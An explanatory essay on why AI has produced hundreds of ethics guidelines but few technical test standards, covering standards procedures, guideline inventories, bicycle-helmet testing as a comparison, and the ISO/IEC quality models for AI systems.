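# Why AI Has Many Ethics Principles and Few Technical Standards for Testing

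## What ethics principles, technical standards and tests are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks such as recognising faces, ranking job applicants or answering questions in ordinary language. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of documents on what AI should be like, and most list the same few qualities, such as fairness, safety, robustness and transparency. Far fewer documents explain how an engineer could check whether a particular system has them.

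An ethics principle is a general statement of how AI should be, such as "AI should be fair", with no procedure for checking it. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised standards body sets requirements, guidance or methods for common use. A test standard is a technical standard for testing a product for a stated property. The international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Someone who tries out a chatbot for an afternoon learns something about it but has not run a test in this sense, because they followed no procedure that others could repeat.

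A committee cannot copy a principle such as "AI should be fair" into a standard as it stands. The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2018 edition) allow only requirements that someone can verify against objective criteria. The rules forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they let a committee specify how long a product will last only if a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time.

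### How a general demand becomes a test

"A bicycle helmet should protect the rider's head" is a principle. The United States took four years to turn it into a compulsory test. Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act in 1994 and left the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to issue the requirements. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) drew them from existing voluntary standards.

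CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* outlines the impact test. A laboratory needs at least eight helmets of each size of a model, as sold. It keeps two at room temperature, two in the cold (−17 to −13 °C), two in the heat (47 to 53 °C) and two under water, for 4 to 24 hours. The tester must test each helmet within two minutes of taking it out of the cold, heat or water. The helmet sits on a dummy head with an instrument inside that measures acceleration, and a rail or wire guides the head down onto an anvil. The helmet must hit the flat anvil at 6.2 metres per second, which takes a drop of about 2 metres, and anvils shaped like a hemisphere or a kerb at 4.8 metres per second. Four of the helmets take four blows each, on different spots, and the other four take one blow each on the kerb anvil. A model fails if any of its helmets shows a peak acceleration above 300 g, or 300 times the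 acceleration of gravity.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a helmet does not meet the standard if the regulator can make it fail with even one permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order of blows and conditioning, even if it passes with all the others.

The helmet rule settles six things, and every test standard has to settle the same six, by itself or together with another document.

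| What has to be fixed | The question it answers | The helmet rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | What exactly goes on the test bench? | At least eight helmets of each size of a model, as sold, with and without attachments |
| Property | Which quality is the test about? | Reducing the force on the head in an impact |
| Procedure | What does the tester do, with what equipment and under what conditions? | Conditioning, then guided drops onto set anvils at set speeds |
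| Metric | Which quantity comes out? | Peak acceleration inside the dummy head |
| Acceptance threshold | Which value counts as a pass? | No more than 300 g in any impact |
| Report | What must the tester record, and who can see it? | Records of all tests, which the maker keeps for at least three years and hands to the regulator within 48 hours of a request |

The ISO/IEC drafting rules are similar. A clause on a test method covers the apparatus, samples, procedure, calculation and precision of results, and test report, in that order. The report must identify the sample, the standard and its year, the method, the result, any departure from the procedure, anything unusual, and the date. If several methods are adequate, a committee should in principle choose one.

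The pass threshold is the part of a test most often set in a separate document. A test-method standard specifies how to run a test but doesn't require anyone to run it. That requirement comes from a law, a contract or another standard, which can also set the threshold. Without a threshold, the results can't be classed as a pass or a fail.

The 300 g limit doesn't follow from the words "protect the rider's head". A helmet that reaches 299 g passes and one that reaches 301 g fails, although the difference to the rider is slight. The test also covers only part of the original demand, and CPSC requires every helmet to carry a warning that no helmet can protect against all possible impacts. Regulators accept the narrower requirement because it lets two laboratories reach the same verdict on the same helmet.

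One ethics principle is that software that ranks job applicants should be fair. The object tested could be the ranking model alone, or the model together with the recruiter who reads its list. The property could be equal treatment of equally qualified people, or similar success rates across groups. Someone must then choose the applicants' files for the trial, a measure of unfairness, and the largest gap that still counts as a pass. Each of these choices has several defensible answers, and the principle does not help anyone choose among them.

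### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most of the relevant international standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which nominate the experts who draft the standards and vote on the drafts. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards. Each country takes part in SC 42 through its own channel. The United States does so through INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, according to *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

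In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to join it through their national bodies, according to the European Commission. JTC 21 can adopt international standards whole, but it also writes harmonised standards, which the Commission requests to support a law, in this case the EU AI Act. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

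The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes its own standards and sometimes publishes joint standards with ISO and IEC, such as the general software-testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119.

### From proposal to publication

Since January 2026, ISO and IEC have shared one set of procedures, which includes the steps for developing an International Standard (ISO/IEC, 2026). "Participating members" are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in a committee.

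| Stage | Document | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | A ballot, normally of 12 weeks: two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) nominate experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | 8 to 16 weeks of comments, after which the chair judges whether consensus exists |
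| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | A 12-week vote: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | A six-week vote with the same two conditions |
| Publication | International Standard | Corrections and release within six weeks |

Consensus here means general agreement, with no important interest group sustaining its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and a determined objector has a right to be heard but no veto.

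The ballots and the comment period alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths, although a committee can skip some steps when there is clear agreement. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, but this deadline can be extended once, by up to a year. The limit excludes time that laboratories spend trying out a draft method on comparable samples to see whether their results agree. If a subject is not mature enough for drafting, a committee can open a preliminary work item, which lapses after 24 months if nobody turns it into a proposal.

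These abbreviations appear in document numbers, so readers can often tell from the number how far a text has come. In ISO's published list of SC 42's work, as of June 2026, ISO/IEC FDIS 24970 on AI system logging was one vote from publication. ISO/IEC AWI 25870, on the data to record when reporting AI incidents, was an approved work item at the start of the process.

### Standards, specifications and reports

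SC 42 publishes other types of documents besides International Standards, and the differences matter when someone claims that a standard for testing AI exists.

An International Standard has normally passed both of the later votes and can contain requirements, which are written with the word "shall". A Technical Specification (TS) can also contain requirements, but it needs only one eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority. Committees choose this form when the subject is still developing or when a draft standard did not win enough votes. Competing Technical Specifications may offer different solutions to the same problem. ISO describes the form as a way to put a text into immediate use and collect feedback, possibly before developing it into a full standard. SC 42's overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, is a Technical Specification.

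A Technical Report (TR) contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to one. Under ISO/IEC procedures, it may not contain recommendations or permissions either, and a simple majority is enough to publish it. It can survey the state of the art or give the reasoning behind a standard. For example, ISO/IEC TR 42106, an overview of benchmarking for the quality of AI systems, can describe how people compare systems but cannot require anyone to compare them that way.

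None of these documents binds anyone on its own. A standard becomes compulsory when a law or a contract refers to it.

### Testing the product or auditing the organisation

A management-system standard deals with how an organisation runs its processes and does not measure the product itself. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality management. ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers, state that ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products", and that a certificate does not mean that the product meets any standard.

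A helmet factory with such a certificate has shown an auditor that it runs its processes as ISO 9001 requires. Only the drop test can show whether its helmets stay under 300 g. The certificate should still give confidence that the factory can consistently meet customer and legal requirements, but only if somebody has written those requirements down. Where no product test exists, an organisation with a well-run management system works towards targets it has set for itself.

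The AI counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023. A company can therefore hold a certificate for its AI management system even if nobody has measured how accurate, fair or robust its AI systems are.

Under ISO/IEC's drafting rules for ordinary products, by contrast, committees should express requirements as performance wherever possible. For example, a standard should require a table to withstand a stated load, and leave the maker to decide whether it has four wooden legs. Committees should usually specify tests on the finished product instead of requirements on the manufacturing process. The rules allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where an inspector has to check how the maker built them. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that performance tests can be long, complicated and expensive.

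### Verification, validation, oracles and conformity

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. In NIST's example, a software firm verifies that it has built what the client specified, and the client validates that the system serves its business. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the client specified the wrong thing. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, verification checks claims about what has already happened and validation checks claims about a future use, so a conformity assessor and a software engineer can use the same words to mean different things.

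A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. For a calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. For a program that sorts photographs, it is usually a set of labels that people attached by hand, and for a chatbot's summary of a novel, it may be only a reader's judgement.

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether requirements are met, and it can draw on tests, inspections and audits. The assessor can be the maker (first-party), a customer or other user (second-party), or a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product (third-party). The helmet regulator relies largely on first-party assessment. Makers and importers certify their own helmets on the basis of a reasonable testing programme.

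### What is different about machine learning

Most current AI systems rest on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples. This upsets several habits of software testing.

In a payroll program, a tester can read and check each rule the programmer wrote. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data, and no line of code contains the rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post. According to NIST, the data can shape a model's behaviour in ways that people find hard to trace, and the dataset may be unavailable or too large to review. Testers of ordinary software also like to test the parts of a system separately, but this often works badly with AI because it is hard to predict how an unpredictable model will affect whatever developers build on top of it.

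The outputs are also often probabilistic. A language model can give two different answers to the same question, so a single correct answer proves little. If a system fails on 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, it has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of getting through ten attempts without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 attempts in a row without a failure, and even then the result holds only for the kind of question in the sample.

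The specification is also usually incomplete. Developers use machine learning largely because nobody can fully define what counts as a pedestrian in an image or as a helpful reply. Testers therefore have little to verify the system against, and the oracle has to come from human labels or judgement, on which people can disagree. NIST adds that people cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria.

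Test results for AI systems also go out of date. An undamaged helmet is much the same months after it passes a test, but an AI system may have kept learning, or the people and surroundings it deals with may have changed.

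## Hundreds of ethics guidelines and a handful of test standards: the counts and the reasons

Jessica Fjeld led one of the early counts of AI ethics documents. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to appear "every other day". Several research teams tried to count the documents, but they used different criteria for what to include, so their totals are not directly comparable.

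### Inventories of ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Of these, 88% came out after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The team grouped the documents' ethical terms under 11 principles.

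| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, and the same principle can cover different demands. Under transparency, some documents call for developers to disclose their source code, and others call for disclosure of the system's limitations, the use of data or even investments in AI. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, and proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

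*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines that had mattered in international debate. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, and certification of AI products appeared in four. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) cites this study for the finding that only 9% of guidelines propose technical implementations. That 9% is two of the 21 documents: the European Commission expert group's guidelines, which contain very few technical notes, and a report on malicious uses of AI. A later version of the study covers 22 guidelines and finds technical notes in only one, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Even a technical note falls well short of a test procedure.

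*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) covers only 36 prominent documents so that readers can compare them side by side. It groups 47 principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document. Corrêa and colleagues report that Fjeld's team also noticed a gap between stating a principle and applying it, since many documents gave no means of reaching their goals and hardly anyone had tried the more practical methods.

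AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a public database run by a non-profit, held 167 guidelines after its last update in April 2020. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the more than 160 documents collected by then. Such a mechanism could be a professional body with the power to punish members, or a company ombudsperson who can question the company's decisions. However, AlgorithmWatch deliberately left out legislation, so some of the shortage results from how it selected documents.

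Corrêa and colleagues started from AlgorithmWatch's collection and another of 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. They ended up with 200 documents from 37 countries, in which they identified 17 principles. Nearly two-thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Only 2% had practical content, which the team defined as tools for putting principles into effect, such as self-assessment surveys or software for reducing bias. The team found non-binding guidance in 98% of the documents and binding rules in 4.5%, and some documents contained both. Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules.

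The largest recent inventory, the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), is broader and covers 734 AI policy instruments up to 2024. More than half are government programmes or national strategies. Recommendations and voluntary commitments, the two categories closest to ethics guidelines, together account for 305. Laws and binding agreements account for 24, or about 3%.

Systems of Public Algorithms (2025), a project at the University of the Andes in Bogotá, built a narrower database of 113 documents on how public bodies should buy, build and use AI. Just over half are binding, 41 date from 2025, and only eight mainly set out principles. Public bodies seem to have moved from general principles to instructions for themselves, but an instruction to assess a system before use still doesn't specify how to test it.

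### What SC 42 has published

In December 2020, ISO listed six published standards from SC 42 and 22 in development. By June 2026, it listed 43 published documents and 49 in development, plus one it had withdrawn. These totals include Technical Reports and amendments as well as full International Standards. The table sorts them by title.

| Subject | Published | In development | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
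| Vocabulary, concepts and overviews | 10 | 12 | AI terminology; use cases; transparency taxonomy |
| Management and process | 7 | 8 | Management system; risk management; impact assessment |
| Data | 13 | 5 | Data quality; big data architecture |
| Particular qualities and techniques | 7 | 12 | Functional safety; treatment of unwanted bias; human oversight |
| Testing and measurement of AI systems | 6 | 12 | Classification performance; robustness; red teaming |
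| Total | 43 | 49 | |

Some titles could go in more than one row. For example, a published document on data quality measures counts under data because it deals with datasets, not finished systems. Moving two or three entries would not change the proportions much.

The six published documents on testing and measurement are a method for assessing classification performance, two parts of a series on the robustness of neural networks, a quality model, guidance on evaluating quality, and an overview of AI testing. Five of them can contain requirements; the first robustness part cannot, because it is a Technical Report. Only two of those five have titles that name a way of examining a system: the document on assessing classification performance and the second robustness part, on checking robustness with formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

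The 12 testing documents in development include revisions of three of the six already published. Half are still at the preparatory stage, including those on red teaming and on systems that generate text. The closest to publication is the overview of benchmarking, another Technical Report. Even so, SC 42 is giving testing more attention than it used to, since testing makes up about a quarter of its work in progress, compared with a seventh of what it has published.

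### Speed and cost

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that principles are quick and cheap to produce. In Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's principles were 75 words long, OpenAI's charter was 441 and Google's principles were 882. A company can publish such a text as soon as its managers agree on it, whereas an international standard has to pass its ballots first.

This accounts for the order of events but doesn't account well for what has happened since. SC 42 added 37 published documents in five and a half years, so it had the capacity to publish, but it used most of that capacity on other subjects. A committee can also publish faster by issuing a Technical Specification. Some ethics documents were also slow to write. The first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* runs to more than 108,000 words.

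### Agreement on vague words

People who disagree about fairness can all sign a statement that AI should be fair, but their disagreement becomes clear when someone has to write down what to measure.

Corrêa and colleagues give examples of how widely the definitions differ. One document includes algorithmic audits in its definition of transparency. Another doesn't mention audits and defines transparency as letting people examine the underlying model and data, with explanations suited to each audience. A developer could meet either definition without meeting the other. Similarly, fairness means spreading economic opportunity in one document and avoiding unjust harm in another.

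If this explanation is right, committees should make the most progress on properties whose meaning is least disputed. SC 42's list fits that prediction. Its two published methods deal with classification performance and robustness, and although it has also published two documents on bias, neither mentions a test in its title. But vagueness can't be the whole reason. People argue much less about what a classification error is than about what fairness is, yet only one published document covers how to measure classification performance, and SC 42 is already revising it.

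### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI guidelines use principles that resemble those of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

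Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to act in their patients' interests. AI developers mostly work for private companies, which owe their fiduciary duties mainly to shareholders, and nobody in AI development has a standing equivalent to a patient's. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but argues that strict regulation stops it from overriding patients' well-being.

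Medicine also has a long professional history, and its members have revised its norms after failures. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi medical crimes, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with no common culture, and computing's codes of ethics are shorter and more theoretical than medicine's. Developers may never see the effects of their choices, and faults can rarely be traced to one person. All this makes it hard to say what a good AI developer does.

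Medicine has developed proven methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies judge difficult cases, and their decisions guide later ones. In AI, someone must turn a principle into a norm and the norm into a technical requirement, and justify each step separately. Wide agreement on the principle does not mean agreement on the requirement. Methods for building values into design exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities. These methods bring ethical questions into the design process, but they are hard to use for measuring how far the finished product reflects a given value.

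The last difference is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence. Software developers generally need no licence, and the IEEE or the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can at most expel them, which doesn't stop them working. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt also cites a review of many studies, which found that codes changed behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

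Mittelstadt asked why principles may have little effect, which is a different question from why test standards are scarce. Bicycle helmets show that a field can have test standards without a profession like medicine behind it. Helmet makers are not a licensed profession with a century of ethical codes, yet their product has a precise compulsory test. Helmets did have a workable measurement and a regulator with legal power, which correspond to Mittelstadt's points about methods and accountability. They also had a narrow shared aim, because nobody disputes that less force on the head is better.

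### Reputation without obligation

Hagendorff argues that companies' guidelines serve to persuade legislators that industry can govern itself without new laws. Mittelstadt adds that a developer loses nothing by signing a vague code and can gain trust immediately. As evidence that commitment can be weak, Haas and Gießler point out that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the IEEE's guidelines, although many of their engineers are IEEE members.

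However, companies wrote only 19 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' review and 24% of the 200 in Corrêa and colleagues' sample. Most of the rest came from governments, universities, charities and professional bodies, which usually had no AI product to shield from regulation. Governments preferred non-binding texts too. Hagendorff and Mittelstadt also infer the motive from what companies stood to gain, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that many of the promises may be genuine.

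A company that wants a good reputation could also advertise a test result, if a recognised test existed. The wish for a good reputation therefore explains the large number of principles better than the shortage of tests.

### Laws that asked for no tests

In other industries, the law has often created demand for tests. The list of harmonised standards for the EU's Machinery Directive has 529 entries (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021, *AI at work*). US federal law requires makers of medical devices to keep records showing how they checked a design against its intended use. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues trace the practice of auditing such devices to disasters with products such as infusion pumps. The group, some of whom then worked at Google, proposed that AI companies audit their products against their own published principles "in the absence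 of more formalized and universal standards".

AI had no comparable law during the boom in principles. In January 2025, the Igarapé Institute found only three comprehensive AI laws, in the EU, China and Peru, all of which had come into effect in 2023 or 2024. Older laws on discrimination and privacy applied to AI, but a ban on discrimination doesn't give laboratories a procedure for testing a model, and it gives companies little reason to pay for testing until someone sues.

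The timing supports this explanation, since JTC 21 was created in the same year that the Commission proposed the AI Act. But legal demand has not been enough by itself. Experts need much longer to devise a test than a legislature needs to order one, and the European bodies later missed the deadlines for the standards that are to support the Act.

### Measures without thresholds

The remaining explanation is that nobody knew how to test for these properties. NIST takes a similar view. Its draft standard on AI testing leaves the choice of test methods open because NIST considers the methods too immature to standardize.

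Researchers had proposed many measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) searched computing papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023, for ways of measuring how well an AI system follows the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues identified. It found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness had 367, transparency 167, privacy 112 and trust 84. The other seven principles had 79 between them.

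A committee drafting a fairness test in 2023 could thus have chosen among hundreds of candidate measures, but it would have found much less help with the other parts of a test standard. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that stated a criterion discussed where to set the threshold. Some criteria were vague. For example, papers on transparency proposed that a good explanation should be "sparse" or "stable" but left practitioners to decide how sparse or how stable.

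Another difficulty was that most measures looked only at the model or its output, although harm can also come from how people use the output. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had linked a measurement of one component to harm that users later suffered. Without that link, a committee has little basis for saying that a system that scores 0.9 is safer or fairer in use than one that scores 0.8.

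A narrower version of the explanation therefore holds. AI had plenty of metrics but few agreed thresholds and little evidence of what the metrics predict. This is partly a scientific problem that more studies could reduce, and partly the old disagreement about values, because evidence alone can't settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

The availability of methods may have influenced which principles became popular. Hagendorff noticed that guidelines most often mentioned qualities for which engineers already had technical fixes or could develop them. Corrêa and colleagues similarly suggest that transparency became the most common principle because research on explaining models was older and had more to offer than research on topics such as truthfulness.

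### Does the count mislead?

Comparing 200 guidelines with two test methods overstates the gap because the guidelines repeat one another. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that a 2018 review by Floridi and colleagues found 47 principles in six documents and reduced them to five. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the principles in their 200 guidelines under 17 headings. The inventories of guidelines also overlap, so adding their totals would count many documents twice. If we count distinct ideas, there are fewer principles (17) than documents published by SC 42 (43).

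Principles don't each need their own standard. A method for counting classification errors can test accuracy, and also fairness if the tester repeats the count for each group of people. The quality model ISO/IEC 25059 covers many qualities in one document. One good standard can also be enough for a whole industry, as with bicycle helmets, whereas each company will naturally publish its own statement of principles.

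SC 42 is also only one of the bodies that write standards. In 2021, Becker and colleagues surveyed nine, including the IEEE, the German institute DIN and the European telecommunications institute ETSI, for standards relevant to AI in factories and personnel departments, and found the same imbalance. The IEEE had published only one of the 13 standards planned for its series on ethics in autonomous systems, which covered assessing effects on human well-being. Apart from a few documents still in development, the AI standards they found for factories mostly defined terms and concepts. The main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, IEC 61508, did not deal with AI's peculiarities. For systems at its lowest safety level, it neither recommended nor advised against using AI to correct faults.

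Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, extracted 121 ways of putting AI principles into practice from 100 documents and websites, a count that doesn't depend on any one standards body. These included 28 pieces of software, 26 sets of guidelines, 20 laws and regulations, and only eight standards. The sample is small, but software outnumbered standards by more than three to one, which is consistent with a field that has many methods and little agreement on which to use.

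The ratio of documents is therefore a poor measure of the problem. A fairer one is whether a tester can find a published standard that sets out how to check a given principle. SC 42 has published one method for robustness, which matters for avoiding harm. It also has documents on terms, aims and treatment for transparency and fairness, the two principles that appear in most guidelines. None of these has a test method in its title, although researchers have proposed more than 500 measures for the two principles. Nothing comparable exists for dignity and solidarity. The few measures Rismani and colleagues found for them all concern how people interact with a system's output, such as a questionnaire on whether users feel that it treats them as less than human. No test of the software alone could replace these measures.

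## Mapping principles to measurable qualities: the ISO quality model and Singapore's AI Verify

To test for a principle such as transparency, someone first has to turn it into a quality that a system can have more or less of. Two projects have tried to do this for many principles at once. ISO and IEC started from engineers' definitions of software quality and later added qualities specific to AI. Singapore's government started from ethics principles and looked for ways to check each one, and this work became a framework and toolkit called AI Verify.

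### How a quality model works

The ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), organizes software quality as a tree. Each quality model has several characteristics, each characteristic has sub-characteristics, and at the bottom are measures, formulas that produce a number. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) gives this example of a branch.

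| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Quality model | Product quality |
| Characteristic | Reliability |
| Sub-characteristic | Maturity |
| Measure | Mean time between failures |
| Data needed | Hours of operation; number of failures |

If a booking system runs for 3,000 hours and fails three times, its mean time between failures is 1,000 hours, and two testers with the same logs will get the same figure. The formula doesn't include a threshold for acceptable reliability, and 1,000 hours might be fine for a booking system but far too short for a hospital ventilator.

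SQuaRE has one model for product quality, which concerns the software itself, and another for quality in use, which concerns what happens when people use it. ISO/IEC 25010 defines the characteristics of a product, and a separate document, ISO/IEC 25023, contains formulas for measuring them.

### The 2019 comparison with the EU's ethics guidelines

Hiroshi Kuwajima of the car-parts maker DENSO and Fuyuki Ishikawa of Japan's National Institute of Informatics examined SQuaRE in two passes. They first reviewed the data its measures require, looking for measures that would not work for machine learning.

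Many measures count functions. Functional coverage, for example, compares the number of functions missing from a program with the number in its specification. This works for a payroll program, whose specification lists its functions. A pedestrian detector has a single large function, which succeeds on some images and fails on others, so there are no separate functions to count. Kuwajima and Ishikawa proposed splitting the test images into groups, such as a type of pedestrian in a type of weather, and treating each group as a function.

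The score then depends on how the tester splits the images into groups. Suppose a detector passes a group if it finds 95% of the pedestrians in it. If the tester splits the images by weather, the detector passes in sun and rain but fails in snow, so its coverage is two out of three, or 67%. If the tester also separates adults from children, the detector may fail on children in rain and on everybody in snow. The same detector would then pass three groups out of six, or 50%. A standard could prevent this by prescribing the groups, but Kuwajima and Ishikawa expected that the right groups would differ between applications and that choosing them would require experts in each.

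Another measure, cyclomatic complexity, can still be calculated but is uninformative. It counts the independent paths through a program's code, because a program with many paths is hard to maintain. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has only one such path, so it always gets the same score. For some other measures, no technique existed. For instance, SQuaRE includes a measure of how long a modification takes, but developers generally can't tell in advance how long they will have to train a model.

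In the second pass, Kuwajima and Ishikawa examined the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group had published in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven main requirements, divided into sub-requirements, each with a checklist of questions. The researchers went through all the questions and tried to find a place in SQuaRE for each sub-requirement. The table shows their main results alongside ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems that ISO/IEC published in June 2023.

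| Subject in the guidelines | SQuaRE in 2019 | Addition proposed in the study | ISO/IEC 25059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy and rights | No specific item | Mitigation of risk to human autonomy | Items in a note on societal and ethical risks |
| Human control and understanding | Usability, in a narrower sense | Controllability, explainability, collaboration effectiveness | User controllability, intervenability, transparency |
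| Fairness | No specific item | Mitigation of risk from unfair bias | An item in the same note |
| Privacy | Security, in part | Privacy | An item in the same note |
| Accuracy | Functional completeness and correctness | Splitting of test data; allowance for uncertainty | Functional correctness, with a note that machine-learning systems usually make some errors |

The study left out sub-requirements about an organisation's conduct, such as consulting stakeholders and offering redress, and about effects on society and democracy. Even so, Kuwajima and Ishikawa concluded that SQuaRE did not cover most of the guidelines. That conclusion depends on their own judgement in sorting the requirements, and they don't report asking anyone else to repeat the sorting.

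The overlap between their proposals and the later standard doesn't show that one influenced the other. ISO/IEC (2023) traces the need for a new model to an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, which found that SQuaRE did not deal adequately with unpredictable, data-driven systems.

### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds

The standard keeps the ordinary software characteristics and adds six sub-characteristics.

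| Sub-characteristic | Part of | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | Usability | A user can intervene in the system's functioning in good time |
| Intervenability | Security | An operator can intervene in time to prevent harm |
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | The system can learn from data or its own earlier actions and use this in later predictions |
| Robustness | Reliability | The system keeps up its performance under any circumstances |
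| Transparency | Usability and satisfaction | The people concerned receive appropriate information about the system |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Freedom from risk | The system reduces potential risks to society |

Fairness has no sub-characteristic of its own, although every document in Fjeld's comparison included it. It appears in the note to the definition of societal and ethical risk mitigation, in a list that also includes accountability, privacy, respect for the rule of law and labour practices. The note brings these principles into the quality model but doesn't break any of them down further. In 2021, Becker and colleagues had called for more attention to fairness, non-discrimination and data protection in standard test procedures, and had suggested SQuaRE as one place to address them.

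### Names without measures

Naming and defining a quality specifies only one of the six things a test standard must specify, the property. A draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) describes each new quality at some length but gives no formulas, and some of the descriptions show why a formula would be hard to write.

Robustness applies "under any circumstances", but no tester can try them all. More functional adaptability isn't always better, because a system that learns from its own decisions may improve or may reinforce a human prejudice. A threshold such as "at least 0.8" therefore makes little sense for it. The draft also mentions possible trade-offs between robustness, correctness and efficiency, so raising a system's score on one may lower its score on another.

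In January 2024, SC 42 published a companion document on evaluating AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 25058. For ordinary sub-characteristics, such as how well a system recovers from a failure, ISO/IEC TS 25058 mostly refers readers to the existing formulas in 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2024). For the qualities specific to AI, it gives advice. Its introduction explains that it does not state exact measurements and thresholds because these vary with the nature of each system. It leaves the details of test methods to other standards, such as the 29119 series.

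Some of this advice is almost specific enough to use as a test. For user controllability, ISO/IEC recommend trying each control function and checking whether it works, how long it takes, how many operations it needs, and whether it behaves consistently after the tester deliberately causes a fault. A buyer who added a requirement such as "the operator must be able to take over within two seconds" would have most of a test procedure.

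For robustness, the document replaces "any circumstances" with a bounded domain of normal operating conditions with clearly defined attributes. Testers can run scenarios across that domain, introduce random noise and look for where the system breaks. The organisation then decides for itself whether the system is robust enough.

The advice on transparency is the least testable. Information for stakeholders should be "open, comprehensive and understandable", but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a leaflet meets that description. ISO/IEC's drafting rules would not allow this wording as a requirement, but here it is only a recommendation.

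The variety of AI systems is a good reason to leave out thresholds but a weaker reason to leave out measures. Mean time between failures has the same formula for booking systems and ventilators, though the acceptable values are very different. A committee could define how to calculate accuracy loss under noise and let each industry decide how much loss to accept. The more likely reason for leaving out measures is that experts had not yet agreed on the formulas, which would fit NIST's view that AI test methods are still immature.

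### The revisions under way

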